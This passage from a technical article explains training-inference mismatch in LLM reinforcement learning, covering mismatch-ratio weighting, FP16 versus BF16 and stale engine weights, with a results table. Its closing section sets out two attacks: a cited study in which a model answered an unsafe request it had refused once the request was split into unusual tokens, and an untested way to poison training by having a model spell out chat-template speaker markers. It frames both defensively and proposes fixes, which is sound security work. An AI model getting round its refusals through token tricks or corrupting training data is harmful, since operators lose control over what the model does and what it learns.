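Yao and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's contribution to training by its mismatch ratio, up to a limit. If the engine gave a token a probability of 10% and the trainer gives it 5%, the token counts half as much. In the two-token example, this reduces the average push to zero. The limit prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating, but it leaves some of the error uncorrected. In the *Diagnosing* experiments, the best results with vLLM came from combining these weights with a rule that discarded whole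 answers with too much mismatch. This combination came close to VeXact. However, the operator has to choose the limits, and discarding answers loses useful data.

Another approach tries to reduce the rounding errors themselves. Most large models use BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range but keeps only about eight binary digits of precision. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps eleven digits of precision, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, from October 2025, attributes the problem to BF16 and claims that switching to FP16 "effectively eliminates" it. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports that FP16 was also more stable in its own check.

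The claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Adding numbers in a different order still gives different results in FP16, though the errors are smaller. Kellogg (2025), describing the paper's charts, notes that some BF16 runs collapsed while others stayed close to the FP16 ones. FP16 also covers a smaller range of values, so very large numbers can overflow. But switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code, so it is easy to try first.

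Identical calculations, as in VeXact, remove the rounding mismatch completely, but they slow the engine because it can't use some of its usual shortcuts. An operator may therefore prefer to use them as a reference for checking faster corrections.

The right correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. To save time, some systems let the engine keep using old weights while the trainer continues to update them. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with an engine that used current weights but stored them in a low-precision 8-bit format. They trained a small Qwen model on number puzzles for 40 steps. One correction they tested, *score centering*, subtracts the unwanted average push, which is q − p in the two-token example.

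| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit engine | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Correction weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the engine had current weights in ordinary precision. The test had only 64 puzzles, with eight attempts at each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the differences in the last column are much larger. Li and colleagues explain that the error from low precision stays about the same throughout training, while the gap caused by old weights grows. Any bias left after correction moves the model further from the engine's old copy, which increases the next bias. Neither correction fully stops this loop, so they recommend giving the engine fresh weights as soon as the correction becomes unreliable.

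### Could an attacker use these mismatches?

None of the works in this section demonstrates a deliberate attack on training through different token splits, chat templates or probabilities. That doesn't rule one out, but an attacker would face practical obstacles. Many reinforcement learning runs use tasks chosen by the operator, which outsiders can't easily influence. Services that train on live users' sessions or ratings are more exposed, though outsiders still have little control over rounding errors.

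The closest known attack targets a model in use. Dong and Qin cite a 2025 study in which a model refused an unsafe request split into tokens in the standard way but answered it when the split was unusual. The attacker must control the token numbers, whereas ordinary users send text, which the operator's tokeniser splits in the standard way. Operators should therefore be careful about giving customers access to a training interface that accepts token numbers.

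A user might be able to attack training by asking a model to write out the characters of the speaker marker that opens a user's turn. The model might do this with ordinary tokens, which have no special meaning. But if the trainer splits the saved text again, some tokenisers would convert those characters into the real marker, and the rest of the model's answer would appear in the training data as something the user wrote. Nobody appears to have tested this as an attack, though Dong and Qin found a few answers that spelled out special markers in ordinary tokens, and excluded them from their counts. Storing the model's token numbers would prevent the conversion. For text that users type, the operator also has to configure the tokeniser to treat imitation markers as ordinary characters.
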